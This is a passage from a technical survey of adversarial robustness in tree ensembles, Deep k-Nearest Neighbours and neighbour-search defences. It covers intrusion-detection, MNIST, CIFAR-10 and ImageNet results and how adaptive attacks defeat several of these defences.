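A weak attack can't explain the disagreement, because Rajhans and Khawarey found changes that worked, while Zaro proved that none existed for almost all of the flows tested. The disagreement must come from differences in the data, the models or what each study counted as a successful attack.

Zaro suggests that many of the trees' thresholds apply to measurements the attacker could not change, such as the server's replies, which would explain why the trees held up so well. Rajhans and Khawarey, by contrast, let the attacker change every measurement. Zaro did not test the explanation, but repeating the exact search with all 82 measurements open to change would test it directly.

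The two studies also measured the radius differently. Rajhans and Khawarey divided each measurement by its standard deviation without taking logarithms first. A few enormous values can make that deviation very large, so an attack that is small in standard deviations may be a huge change for most flows. If most flows carry 1,000 bytes but one in a thousand carries 10 million, the standard deviation is about 316,000 bytes. A change of 0.3 standard deviations is then almost 95,000 bytes, or 95 times the size of a typical flow. On Zaro's scale, a typical measurement of 1,000 could rise only to about 1,900 at radius 0.2.

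The detection threshold probably matters as well. If a detector gives nearly all harmless flows very low scores, its threshold can be set very low and still flag only 1% of them. A malicious flow then has to look almost perfectly harmless to evade detection, whereas an ordinary classifier passes any flow it rates as more likely harmless than malicious. Rajhans and Khawarey also counted harmless inputs that the attack turned into false alarms, which Zaro's detection rate leaves out.

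Differences between the datasets may also contribute, but high clean accuracy does not guarantee robustness. On NF-ToN-IoT and HIKARI-2021, both ensembles correctly classified at least 99.8% of unaltered inputs, yet their indices under Square Attack were all below 0.5.

The robustness ranking of trees and networks changes with the test. In Zaro's study, both tree ensembles were more robust than both networks. On UNSW-NB15, Rajhans and Khawarey measured an index of 0.692 for a small neural network under a one-step gradient attack, far above the forest's 0.184 and XGBoost's 0.299. PGD with a better-chosen step size lowered the network's index only to about 0.67. On the phishing data, the network scored 0.610, between XGBoost and the forest. Neither model family is clearly more robust without a realistic account of what the attacker can change.

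### Attacks missing from the training data

A detector that is robust to altered versions of known attacks may still miss new ones. Zaro retrained every detector six times, each time leaving out one family of attacks, such as port scans or password guessing, and then tested it on that family. The detectors again flagged about 1% of harmless flows. On average, the random forest detected 76.2% of flows from the omitted family, XGBoost 40.2%, the convolutional network 25.8% and the transformer 22.8%.

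An altered flow stays close to the attack it came from, but a new kind of attack can look entirely different. All four detectors caught every distributed denial-of-service flow without having trained on such attacks, probably because they had trained on ordinary denial-of-service attacks. XGBoost detected only 10% of port scans and 4% of password-guessing flows when it had not trained on them.

The results also depended on which flows were in the training sample. The forest detected over 80% of unseen port scans in two of five runs but about a quarter in the other three. On a second dataset, the averages were higher for the trees, at 83.3% for the forest and 71.0% for XGBoost, while the convolutional network reached 28.5%.

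### Choosing splits that survive an attack

Ordinary training builds a tree by repeatedly choosing the split, meaning a measurement and a threshold, that best separates the classes. It ignores how close the training examples are to the threshold. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, illustrate the problem with ten points. One split classifies eight of them correctly, but every point is close enough to the threshold for an attacker to push it across, so robust accuracy is zero. Another split classifies only seven correctly, but all seven stay correct under any change the attacker is allowed to make.

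Chen and colleagues' method scores each possible split after the worst change an attacker could make and picks the split with the best worst-case score. Finding the exact worst case is NP-hard in general, because every example near the threshold could end up on either side. For boosted trees, they check only four cases: no example moves, all the nearby examples go left, all go right, or all switch sides.

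GROOT, a method that Vos and Verwer (2020), in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, introduced, replaces the four cases with a formula. It uses Gini impurity, the chance that two examples drawn at random from a group, with replacement, have different labels. For a group with n₀ harmless and n₁ malicious examples, this is

G = 1 − (n₀/(n₀ + n₁))² − (n₁/(n₀ + n₁))²

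The score of a split is the average impurity of its two sides, weighted by size, and lower is better. If an attacker can move only malicious examples, they raise the score most by spreading them across the two sides in the same proportion as the harmless ones, which makes the split useless for telling the classes apart.

Suppose one split puts 80 of 100 harmless examples and 10 of 100 malicious ones on the left, for a score of 0.25. Another puts 75 harmless and 25 malicious examples on the left and scores 0.375. Lower scores are better, so ordinary training chooses the first. But suppose an attacker can move 40 malicious examples from the right of the first split to the left, while no example is close enough to the second split's threshold to cross it. The attacker would like to have 80 malicious examples on the left of the first split but can only raise their number from 10 to 50. That worsens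 the first split's score to 0.45, so GROOT chooses the second, which still scores 0.375.

GROOT also lets the user limit changes to each measurement separately and forbid changes to some. A spam detector, for example, can assume that only spammers alter their emails.

*Treant* (2019) describes a slower alternative that minimises the training loss directly. If an attacker can push an example to either side of a split, the method counts the larger of the two losses. All of these methods choose one split at a time, so the finished tree may not be the most robust possible. Vos and Verwer (2021), in *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, used exact solvers to optimise whole trees and found that the faster methods came close to the best possible scores.

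Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, built a robustness certificate into the training of boosted ensembles. They find the worst leaf an attacker could reach in each tree and add up the values of those leaves. If the sum is still on the correct side of the cut-off, no permitted change can alter the prediction.

The certificate can be too cautious because a single input may not reach all of the worst leaves at once. In the phishing example, an attacker who can move x by 1 from 3.5 can reach a leaf of −1 in both tree A and tree B. These leaves add up to −2, so the certificate fails. But x must be below 3 to reach the leaf in tree A and at least 4 to reach the one in tree B, so the true minimum is 1 and the prediction is safe.

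Andriushchenko and Hein compute the minimum exactly for stumps, which are trees with only one threshold each. They group the stumps by measurement, find each measurement's minimum by checking every interval the attacker can reach, and add up these minimums.

### Robust trees on tables of measurements

Vos and Verwer tested GROOT on 14 datasets with small single trees, whose exact robust accuracy can be found by checking every leaf an attacker can reach. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, robust accuracy was about 21 percentage points higher on average than with ordinary training. On a spam email dataset, it rose from 34.0% to 87.4%. GROOT did about as well as the method from *Treant* and was about a hundred times faster. Even with robust training, accuracy under attack stayed low on some datasets. On sonar readings, for example, it rose from 4.9% to 43.2%, which is worse than guessing between the two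 classes.

Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025) compared eight methods on six datasets in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*. They chose each attack radius so that an ordinary random forest would lose about a tenth of its accuracy under attack. The table shows the results for detecting fraudulent payments. The random forest in the table had different settings from the one used to choose the radius, and it lost far more than a tenth of its accuracy.

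| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random forest | 77% | 10% | 0.3 s |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 76% | 3% | 2.2 s |
| Random forest with GROOT | 77% | 76% | 2.5 s |
| Random forest, method of Chen and colleagues | 76% | 73% | 2.2 s |
| Boosted trees, method of Chen and colleagues | 74% | 41% | 3.1 s |
| Boosting, method of Andriushchenko and Hein | 78% | 78% | 2,823 s |

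Robust training seems to cause almost no loss of clean accuracy here, but Gerlach and colleagues warn that a model can gain robustness by predicting the larger class most of the time. The detection rate for fraud alone would show whether the robust models are still useful for detecting it.

The gains were much smaller elsewhere. On census records, the ordinary forest already had a robust accuracy of 84%, and the best robust method reached 85%.

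Gerlach and colleagues found that the time needed to check robustness by exact search grew roughly exponentially with the depth and number of trees. The robust random forests took 10 to 100 times longer to check than to train. Boosted trees were generally faster to check.

Adding attacked examples to the training data is simpler than changing the split criterion, but the results are uneven. When Rajhans and Khawarey retrained XGBoost on phishing data that included examples from Square Attack, its index under that attack rose from 0.372 to 0.755. The same retraining lowered the random forest's index from 0.769 to 0.720.

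Kantchelian and colleagues had earlier added new adversarial examples in every round of boosting, each with at most 28 changed pixels. The resulting ensemble was the hardest of their classifiers to fool by changing few pixels, but it was easier to fool than the original ensemble when the changes were measured in the other three norms. Chen and colleagues point out that the first trees never train on examples made against later versions of the ensemble, and that these fragile trees stay in the final model. Their method makes every tree robust from the start.

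### Robust trees on images

Chen and colleagues' method worked well on handwritten digits. For boosted trees that distinguish 2s from 6s, it raised the average ℓ∞ change needed to fool the model from 0.064 to 0.315, as measured by the exact search, while clean accuracy stayed above 99.6%. A black-box attack on the same models gave 0.168 and 0.406, so it overstated the ordinary ensemble's robustness by a factor of more than two and understated how much robust training had helped. For all ten digits, only black-box figures are available. The average change rose from 0.072 to 0.373, and clean accuracy stayed at 98.0%.

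Andriushchenko and Hein certify that their boosted trees have a robust accuracy of at least 87.5% on MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, and at least 76.8% on Fashion-MNIST at radius 0.1. The trees are much more robust than plain 1-NN on MNIST, where an attacker with a radius of only 0.1 makes 1-NN misclassify 27.06% of digits.

On CIFAR-10 at the standard radius of 8/255, however, the certified robust accuracy is only 25.3%, compared with the 32.24% proved for the 2020 network on RobustBench. The leading adversarially trained network achieves 73.71% against known attacks.

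## Deep k-Nearest Neighbours and the attacks that broke it

Two photographs of cats can differ in almost every pixel and still have similar features in a network's later layers. One way to classify photographs with nearest neighbours is therefore to compute features with a network and choose the label using stored training examples. The best-known version is Deep k-Nearest Neighbors (DkNN), by Papernot and McDaniel (2018). It compares an input with the training set at every layer of the network, and outputs a label and a score for how well the training examples support it. Attacks from 2019 made DkNN output wrong labels and made the score much less effective as a safeguard.

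### From neighbours to a credibility score

The network is trained in the ordinary way. DkNN then runs every training example through it and stores the features from each layer with the example's label. For a new input, DkNN finds the k training examples with the most similar features at each layer and notes their labels. It compares features by cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between the two feature vectors.

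For each candidate label j, DkNN counts the neighbours that disagree with it, over all layers:

α(x, j) = Σ over layers of (number of the k neighbours whose label is not j)

The raw count is hard to interpret, because even ordinary inputs have many disagreeing neighbours on a difficult task. DkNN therefore compares it with a calibration set, a group of labelled examples kept out of training. It computes the same count for each calibration example and its true label, and then calculates

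p(x, j) = share of calibration examples with a count of at least α(x, j)

DkNN outputs the label with the largest p and reports that p as the credibility. It also reports a confidence score, 1 minus the second-largest p. An input unlike anything in the training set can have high confidence and low credibility, because every label fits it badly.

In an example with two classes, three layers and five neighbours per layer, each input has 15 neighbours. The calibration set has 20 images. Eight of them have no disagreeing neighbours, four have one, three have two and two have three. The last three images have five, seven and nine respectively.

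| Input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Disagree with "cat" | Disagree with "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered cat | 4 cats, 1 dog | 5 cats | 5 cats | 1 | 14 |
| Altered cat | 4 cats, 1 dog | 2 cats, 3 dogs | 5 dogs | 9 | 6 |

For the unaltered cat, 12 of the 20 calibration images have a count of at least 1 and none has a count of 14, so DkNN outputs "cat" with a credibility of 0.60. For the altered cat, two calibration images have a count of at least 6 and one has a count of at least 9, so DkNN outputs "dog", which scores 0.10 to 0.05 for "cat". The label is wrong, but the low credibility is a warning. If all five neighbours in layer 2 had been cats, the two counts would have swapped and DkNN would have output the right label.

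### The first results

Papernot and McDaniel tested DkNN on MNIST, SVHN and GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs in 43 classes. They used 75 neighbours per layer and 750 to 850 calibration examples. Each cell below gives the plain network's accuracy in per cent, followed by DkNN's. The ℓ∞ radius applies to the two gradient attacks, while Carlini–Wagner searches for a small ℓ2 change.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Clean | One gradient step | Many gradient steps | Carlini–Wagner |
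|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.25 | 99.2 → 99.1 | 27.1 → 54.9 | 0.7 → 16.8 | 0.7 → 94.4 |
| SVHN, 0.05 | 90.6 → 90.9 | 9.3 → 28.6 | 4.7 → 17.9 | 4.7 → 80.5 |
| GTSRB, 0.1 | 93.4 → 93.6 | 12.3 → 22.3 | 6.5 → 13.6 | 3.0 → 74.5 |

DkNN was almost as accurate as the plain network on clean images. But all three attacks targeted the plain network and ignored the neighbour search. As configured here, Carlini–Wagner aims to move an image only just past the point where the network's label changes, so most of the altered image's neighbours probably still had the right label. Taking many gradient steps pushes the image further, and DkNN got more than 80% of the resulting images wrong on every dataset.

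The case for DkNN therefore depended on credibility. Most of its outputs on the altered images had a credibility below 0.5, whereas the plain network often gave a wrong label a probability above 90% under the gradient attacks. Credibility was also low on inputs unrelated to the task. After training on MNIST digits, DkNN gave pictures of letters an average credibility of 6%, while the network's highest class probability averaged 33%. After training on house numbers, the figures for CIFAR-10 photographs were 15% and 52%.

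### Why the design looked promising

A network magnifies a small change layer by layer, so an altered picture of a cat should still have cat-like features in the first layer even if its features in the last layer resemble a dog's. Papernot and McDaniel reasoned that an attacker would also have to change the picture's neighbours in the early layers, which would be hard to do without visibly changing the picture. In their traffic-sign tests, the early-layer neighbours of altered images had a wider mix of labels than those of unaltered images.

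Papernot and McDaniel also tried an adaptive attack. It takes as a guide the image from another class whose first-layer features are most similar to the input's, then alters the input until its first-layer features resemble the guide's. This fooled DkNN on 19.6% of MNIST images at radius 0.3 and on 70.0% of SVHN images at radius 0.1. They pointed out that the images that fooled it often looked ambiguous or had visibly turned into another digit.

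The MNIST figure should have raised suspicion because the many-step attack, which ignored the defence, made DkNN misclassify 83.2% of images at the smaller radius of 0.25. An attack designed for a defence should do at least as well as one that ignores it, so the adaptive attack was probably weak.

### What distance in features leaves out

The 1-NN certificate applies to the space where distances are measured, and a small change to an image's pixels can move its features a long way. Suppose an input's features are at distance 8 from the nearest cat and 12 from the nearest dog. The certificate guarantees that the features must move by at least 2 before the nearest neighbour can be a dog. But if each of four layers can stretch distances by up to a factor of 5, a pixel change of length s can move the features by up to 625s, so the certificate covers only pixel changes shorter than 2/625, or about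 0.003.

An attack on DkNN can succeed without changing the neighbours in every layer, so checking the early layers adds less protection than it seems to. With four layers and 75 neighbours in each, DkNN counts 300 neighbours. If the first layer's neighbours all keep the correct label but those in the other three layers all have the wrong one, the wrong label wins by 225 to 75. Its credibility then depends on how many calibration examples have at least 75 disagreeing neighbours. On a harder dataset, where ordinary images also have neighbours with mixed labels, such an attack will stand out less.

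### A smooth substitute for the vote

Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, designed an attack that exploits both weaknesses. In a neighbour vote, a training example counts only if it is closer to the input than some threshold distance η. They replaced this abrupt step, which has no useful gradient, with a sigmoid, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1:

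σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−4u)), where u is the distance minus η

The sigmoid rises from 0.12 half a unit inside the threshold to 0.5 at the threshold and 0.88 half a unit outside it, and the attack uses this slope to choose a direction.

The attack first picks 75 training examples of one wrong class, those with first-layer features closest to the input's. It then looks for a change δ within the radius that solves

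minimise Σ over examples i and layers λ of σ( ‖f_λ(xᵢ) − f_λ(x + δ)‖ − η_λ )

where f_λ gives the features at layer λ. The curve is nearly flat well inside the threshold, so the attack gains little by pulling an example closer once it is likely to get a vote. The earlier adaptive attack had tried to match a single guide image as closely as possible in the first layer, which is much more than an attacker needs.

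Sitawarin and Wagner rebuilt DkNN with the original settings and ran both attacks on MNIST. The credibility figures for the attacks are averages over the images that fooled DkNN.

| Attack | Size of change | Accuracy | Average credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 98.83% | 0.66 |
| Guide image | ℓ∞ 0.2 | 88.91% | 0.08 |
| Smooth vote | ℓ∞ 0.2 | 17.44% | 0.10 |
| Guide image | ℓ2 about 3.4 | 50.04% | 0.14 |
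| Smooth vote | ℓ2 about 3.4 | 0.59% | 0.38 |

The smooth attack reduced DkNN's accuracy to zero at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3. Andriushchenko and Hein's boosted trees provably classify most digits correctly at the same radius.

The ℓ∞ changes were spread over the whole image and usually left the digit easy to read. Some of the ℓ2 changes made the digit ambiguous, for example by thinning the stroke that separates a 6 from a 5, and this accounts for part of the ℓ2 result. In one example from Sitawarin and Wagner, most of the closest first-layer neighbours still had the right label after the attack, but nearly all of those in the last layer had the wrong one. The first layer had resisted the attack, as Papernot and McDaniel expected, but wrong labels from the other layers outnumbered its correct ones.

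Plain k-NN on raw pixels kept 85.14% accuracy under the same kind of attack at ℓ∞ radius 0.2, but that figure is probably far too high, so it is weak evidence that adding a network made nearest neighbours much less robust. Wang, Liu and colleagues' exact method fooled 1-NN on more than a quarter of digits at half that radius. A larger k may help somewhat, but it seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

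### Why credibility is an expensive filter

Most of the successful ℓ∞ attacks left the image with a credibility below 0.1, so a system could refuse to classify images below that cut-off. Sitawarin and Wagner found that this would lower accuracy on clean digits from 98.83% to 91.15%. It would also let through 28% of the adversarial examples at radius 0.2 and 43% at radius 0.3, even though the attack was not designed to raise credibility.

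DkNN loses clean accuracy because of how it calculates credibility. An input's credibility is the share of calibration examples that had at least as many disagreeing neighbours as it does. If clean inputs resemble the calibration set, a cut-off of t can discard up to about a share t of them, so a cut-off of 0.1 can discard up to about a tenth. The loss is smaller when many examples tie, as they do on MNIST, where over half of the clean digits had a credibility above 0.9.

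A stricter credibility cut-off makes attacks harder. Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, found that reaching a credibility of 0.275 on MNIST took clearly visible changes, with an average ℓ2 size of 3.39. But that cut-off could discard more than a quarter of clean digits. The trade-off would probably be worse on SVHN and GTSRB, where more of the unaltered images have low credibility.

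### AdvKNN, a second way in

Li, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *AdvKNN*, reached the same conclusion with a different method. They trained a single fully connected layer to imitate the neighbour vote. It takes the features from one layer of the main network and predicts what share of the k neighbours has each label. An attacker can then use gradients through this imitation to create adversarial images and try them on the real DkNN.

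Learning the vote shares matters because DkNN adds up votes across layers. An imitation that learned only the winning label would treat a vote of 40 to 35 like one of 75 to 0, although the first is much easier to overturn. Li and colleagues therefore trained the imitation mainly to reduce the difference between predicted and actual shares, with a smaller penalty for getting the winning label wrong.

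The table shows DkNN's accuracy under a many-step gradient attack, first aimed at the plain network and then at the imitation.

| Dataset | Clean | Attack on plain network | Attack on imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.89% | 16.80% | 5.97% |
| SVHN | 90.35% | 17.90% | 10.23% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.28% | 16.28% | 12.88% |

Attacking the imitation lowered DkNN's accuracy by a further 11 points on MNIST and 8 on SVHN, but by about 3 on Fashion-MNIST. Li and colleagues used the attack settings of the original DkNN tests, so their MNIST radius was probably 0.25. The 5.97% is therefore not directly comparable with the 17.44% at radius 0.2. However, they report a smaller average ℓ2 change, 1.49 compared with 3.48 for Sitawarin and Wagner's ℓ∞ attack.

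Their adversarial images were also harder to filter out. At an average ℓ2 change of about 3, the images had a mean credibility of 0.46. In one test, a credibility cut-off of 0.5 caught 71.42% of the adversarial examples but also discarded 47.54% of clean images, close to the calibration argument's limit of half.

### Neighbours as explanations

DkNN's neighbours can still help people understand a network's mistakes. Papernot and McDaniel examined a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football, which a widely used network had labelled "basketball". Earlier researchers had cited the error as possible evidence of racial bias. Of the ten nearest training images in that class, seven showed black players and three showed white players, often with a ball in the air. When Papernot and McDaniel cropped out the football, the label changed to "racket" and the neighbours showed white tennis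 players dressed in white on green lawns. The ball and the background therefore probably influenced the label, though this does not rule out an effect of skin colour.

The same approach can find labelling errors in a dataset. Papernot and McDaniel searched for test images where DkNN's prediction had high credibility but differed from the official label. In MNIST and SVHN, they found images whose official labels were wrong or at least doubtful.

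It is less clear whether neighbours help people without specialist knowledge. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, asked 98 people to judge whether a network had correctly labelled handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script that was meant to be unfamiliar. Half of the 36 labels were wrong. They saw each digit with three training examples of the predicted class. People judged 65% of the labels correctly when the examples were ordinary nearest neighbours. When the examples were chosen to be typical of the class, they judged 70% correctly and took about 13 seconds per digit instead of 16.

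A close neighbour can be a poor explanation of an error because it may be just as odd as the input. A badly written 4 that resembles a 9 will have badly written 9s as its neighbours, which makes the wrong label look reasonable. Typical 9s make the mismatch easier to see. Ford and Keane did not test a group that saw the digits without examples, so their study shows which examples work better but not how much either kind helps.

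An attacker can also manipulate the explanations. In *Robust Nearest Neighbour Retrieval Using Targeted Manifold Manipulation*, Ghosh, Harikumar and Rana (2025) briefly retrain the network so that adding a special pattern to the input pushes it into an extra, artificial class. They then find neighbours by ranking training images by how strongly the same pattern pushes them into that class, instead of by feature distance. This method found the right image more reliably than feature distance did when they darkened the input or added random noise, but both methods failed to retrieve the correct neighbours under adversarial changes.

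### Spotting unfamiliar inputs

Researchers still use neighbours in feature space to detect inputs unlike the training data, usually with simpler methods than DkNN. The version in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) scales each feature vector to length 1 and measures the distance to the k-th nearest reference example. It flags an input if this distance exceeds that of all but a chosen share of the reference data, such as 5%. *Catalyst* (2026) describes a variant that averages the distances to the k nearest examples in the network's second-to-last layer. Neither version uses the neighbours' labels.

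The neighbours can also show why an input is unfamiliar. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025), a network trained only on the digits 0 to 5 labelled an 8 as a 3. The 8's features were closer to those of some stored 2s than to those of any 3, and none of the retrieved images looked much like the 8.

How well such detectors work depends on what information the features preserve. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tested neighbour distance on features from DINOv2, a large general-purpose image network. Those features change so little when an image is corrupted that the distance could not reliably separate corrupted images from clean ones. This stability helps a classifier, which should give a blurred photo of a cat the same label as a sharp one.

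Detectors are also vulnerable to attackers who know about them. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) made large, visible changes to CIFAR-10 photographs without changing the network's correct label. At the largest changes, five volunteers recognised only about 8% of the images, but the network's confidence in the label stayed almost total. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far features lie from a class average relative to the usual spread, flagged all of these images. When Borji added a small penalty for that distance to the attack, the detector flagged none, although the changes were just as large and at least 99% of the images kept their label.

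A k-NN detector using cosine similarity, the measure DkNN uses, flagged none of the images even before Borji adapted the attack. The images' features still pointed in nearly the same direction as those of ordinary training examples, probably because the attack had kept the network's confidence in the label so high. An attacker who targets only the classifier may therefore get past a neighbour-based detector without knowing it is there.

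## Neighbour search over robust features and over billions of images

DkNN failed because a small change to an image could move its features far enough to land among training examples of another class. Researchers tried to fix this by training networks whose features move less, and by searching billions of photographs instead of one training set. Both approaches looked successful at first. But when researchers tested both designs on MNIST with a better attack, neither was harder to fool than an adversarially trained network with no neighbour search.

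### Neighbours among robust features

In *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) reduced DkNN to a plain vote among an input's 75 nearest neighbours at one layer of a trained network.

They tried this with several kinds of network. One was an autoencoder, which learns without labels to compress an image and then reconstruct it. An autoencoder has to keep information about the whole image, whereas a classifier can rely on a few details that separate the classes, and an attacker may be able to alter those details with a small change to the image. Other networks were adversarially trained against ℓ2 changes. The table shows clean accuracy and the average ℓ2 change that fooled each model. In cells with two figures, the first is for the network alone and the second is for the network with neighbour search.

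| Dataset | Features | Clean accuracy | Average change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Raw pixels | 94.6% | 3.14 |
| MNIST | Autoencoder | 95.1% | 3.07 |
| MNIST | Ordinary network | 98.8% → 98.7% | 1.47 → 2.11 |
| MNIST | Adversarially trained network | 94.7% → 97.3% | 2.91 → 3.04 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary network | 93.0% → 93.0% | 0.21 → 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarially trained network | 80.5% → 79.5% | 1.24 → 2.30 |

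Sitawarin and Wagner emphasise their results of 3.07 on MNIST and 2.30 on CIFAR-10. The network contributed almost nothing to the MNIST result, since plain k-NN on raw pixels was slightly harder to fool and only half a point less accurate. The CIFAR-10 result is more interesting because neighbour search nearly doubled the change an attacker needed and lowered clean accuracy by one point. However, neighbour search made the ordinary CIFAR-10 network easier to fool, so it seems to help on photographs only if the features are already robust.

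But the two figures in each cell come from different attacks. The figure for the network on its own was measured with the Carlini–Wagner attack. For the hybrid, Sitawarin and Wagner used an attack that pulls the image's features towards those of a fixed group of training images from another class. If this second attack is weaker, the hybrids will look more robust even if the neighbour search adds no robustness.

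The attack on the hybrids failed badly on one MNIST network, which had been trained adversarially against ℓ∞ changes. With neighbour search, this network seemed very robust until an attack that uses only the output labels fooled it with changes averaging about 2.0. Such a gap between the two attacks is the usual sign of gradient masking. The label-only attack did no better than the original on the autoencoder or the ℓ2-trained network, but it was so slow that Sitawarin and Wagner ran it on only 100 images.

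They also measured how far each MNIST network can stretch a very small change to an image. The largest stretch averaged about 26 for the ordinary network, 1.8 for the adversarially trained one and 1.5 for the autoencoder, which fits their order in the table. An autoencoder with adversarial training had a stretch of only 0.3, yet it was no harder to fool than the others. A network that shrinks every distance also shrinks the gaps between classes, so robustness depends on the size of those gaps relative to the stretch.

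### A certificate for features that cannot move far

That comparison leads to a certificate. Suppose a network f never stretches the distance between two images by more than a factor L:

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

Such a network is called L-Lipschitz. Let δ be the same margin as in the 1-NN certificate for raw pixels, but with distances measured between features. The output then cannot change while the features move by less than δ/2. A pixel change v moves them by at most L‖v‖, so the output stays the same whenever L‖v‖ < δ/2, or

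‖v‖ < δ / (2L)

If the nearest cat is at distance 2 in feature space and the nearest dog is at 3.6, the margin δ is 1.6. With L = 1, no pixel change shorter than 0.8 can turn the output from "cat" to "dog". With L = 4, the guarantee shrinks to 0.2. Multiplying all the features by 10 doesn't improve the guarantee, because it raises both δ and L tenfold.

Sitawarin and Wagner trained an autoencoder whose encoder has Lipschitz constant L = 1, so it cannot place two images farther apart than they were in pixel space. It can enlarge a margin only by pulling images of the same class together more than it pulls different classes together. They therefore trained the autoencoder to reconstruct images well and, up to a limit, to keep images of different classes apart.

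| 1-NN on | Clean accuracy | Average certified radius | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 96.8% | 0.96 | 81% | 41% |
| First layer | 97.0% | 0.86 | 80% | 36% |
| Third layer | 97.5% | 0.43 | 35% | 0.1% |
| Most compressed layer | 97.5% | 0.39 | 27% | 0.01% |

The network made the certificate worse at every layer. Using the most compressed layer raised clean accuracy by 0.7 points but cut the certified radius by more than half. Sitawarin and Wagner attribute the reduction to the network shrinking distances as the image passes through it. An earlier method that certifies a network's ordinary output, without neighbours, reached an average radius of 1.02 at about 95% clean accuracy.

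The guarantee is also conservative. Sitawarin and Wagner's attack on the first-layer version needed an average change of 1.82, about twice the certified radius, and the true average of the smallest change that fools the classifier lies between the two.

### Storing adversarial examples as neighbours

An altered image may have no close neighbours among clean training images, even in a robust network's features. Wang, Chen and Hero (2021), in *Deep Adversarially-Enhanced k-Nearest Neighbors*, therefore add a second collection to search, which holds an adversarial version of every training image under its true label. Their method, DAEkNN, runs on an adversarially trained network and takes one vote among clean neighbours and another among adversarial ones at each chosen layer. The closer group gets more weight:

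weight of adversarial vote = e^(d_clean) / ( e^(d_clean) + e^(d_adv) )

d_clean and d_adv are the distances from the input to its neighbours in each collection. If d_clean is 3 and d_adv is 2, the adversarial vote gets 73% of the weight.

The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radius 8/255, under a PGD attack with ten steps.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
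| Ordinary network | 92.2% | 0.1% |
| DkNN on the ordinary network | 91.8% | 0.1% |
| Adversarially trained network | 85.6% | 31.6% |
| DAEkNN without stored adversarial examples | 79.9% | 46.7% |
| DAEkNN | 78.4% | 50.5% |

On MNIST, with a radius of about 0.31, DAEkNN raised accuracy under attack from 62.3% to 68.3% and lowered clean accuracy from 98.4% to 97.9%.

The stored adversarial examples contributed only 3.8 of the 18.9 points that DAEkNN gained over the adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10. The other 15 came from replacing the network's output with a vote among clean neighbours. But the attack raised the loss of the network's output, whereas DAEkNN votes on features from the third and fourth of five blocks of layers. An attack can change the output without moving those features as far as an attack aimed at them would. DAEkNN's 50.5% is therefore its accuracy under a transferred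 attack, and an attack on the vote itself would probably lower it.

The adversarially trained network was also a weak baseline, because Wang and colleagues trained it at a radius of 4/255 but tested it at 8/255. The 2018 PGD-trained network on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 44.04% at 8/255 against much stronger attacks, and its clean accuracy is almost nine points higher than DAEkNN's.

### Searching billions of photographs

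In *Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search* (2019), Dubey, van der Maaten and colleagues left the network unchanged and enlarged the image collection being searched. They reasoned that an adversarial change produces an image no camera could have taken, so replacing that image with the most similar real photographs should remove the change.

The method finds the 50 photographs whose features are closest to the input's and averages the network's predictions for them. It ignores the network's prediction for the input itself. The photographs need no labels, because the network has classified them in advance. The search takes milliseconds.

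Some neighbours show nothing that belongs to any of the classes, and the network is usually unsure about these. The best of three weighting schemes gives such neighbours little influence. If ŝ₁ is a neighbour's highest class probability and ŝ₂, ŝ₃ and so on are the next ones, its weight is

w = Σ (ŝ₁ − ŝₘ)³, for m from 2 to 21

A neighbour with a probability of 0.9 for one class and 0.005 for each of 20 others gets a weight of about 14.3. A neighbour with 0.3 for its top class and 0.035 for each of the others gets about 0.37, so the confident neighbour counts nearly 40 times as much.

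Dubey and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The attacker could make a change whose ℓ2 length was 6% of the image's own. For a uniformly mid-grey image, this is the length of a shift of about 8/255 in every pixel value. The researchers searched for neighbours in three collections: the 1.3 million ImageNet training images, a billion social-network photographs whose hashtags match the ImageNet classes, and 50 billion photographs chosen at random from the same network.

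| What the attacker has | No defence | 1.3 million | 1 billion, matching | 50 billion, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 76.1% | 47.1% | 68.1% | 67.6% |
| A different network | 4.6% | 31.2% | 58.7% | 49.1% |
| The same network, but no knowledge of the defence | 3.8% | 28.6% | 46.2% | 42.7% |

With a billion photographs, the defence lowered clean accuracy by 8 points and recovered more than half of the accuracy lost to these attacks. Each doubling of the collection added about the same number of points. At equal size, collections with matching hashtags scored 1 to 4 points higher. The collection of 50 billion photographs did worse than the collection of one billion, partly because its photographs were random. Its features were also more heavily compressed.

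Averaging the network's predictions over several crops of the input is a much simpler defence than searching a billion photographs. When the attacker had the same network, it reached 45.6% accuracy, half a percentage point less than the search.

Dubey and colleagues then considered attackers who know about the search. One attack combines the gradient for the image with the gradients for its 50 nearest neighbours. The other pushes the image's features away from those of its original neighbours. When the attacker had the same billion photographs as the defender, the defence offered only limited robustness. In tests where each had 500 million photographs, accuracy fell rapidly as the overlap between their collections grew.

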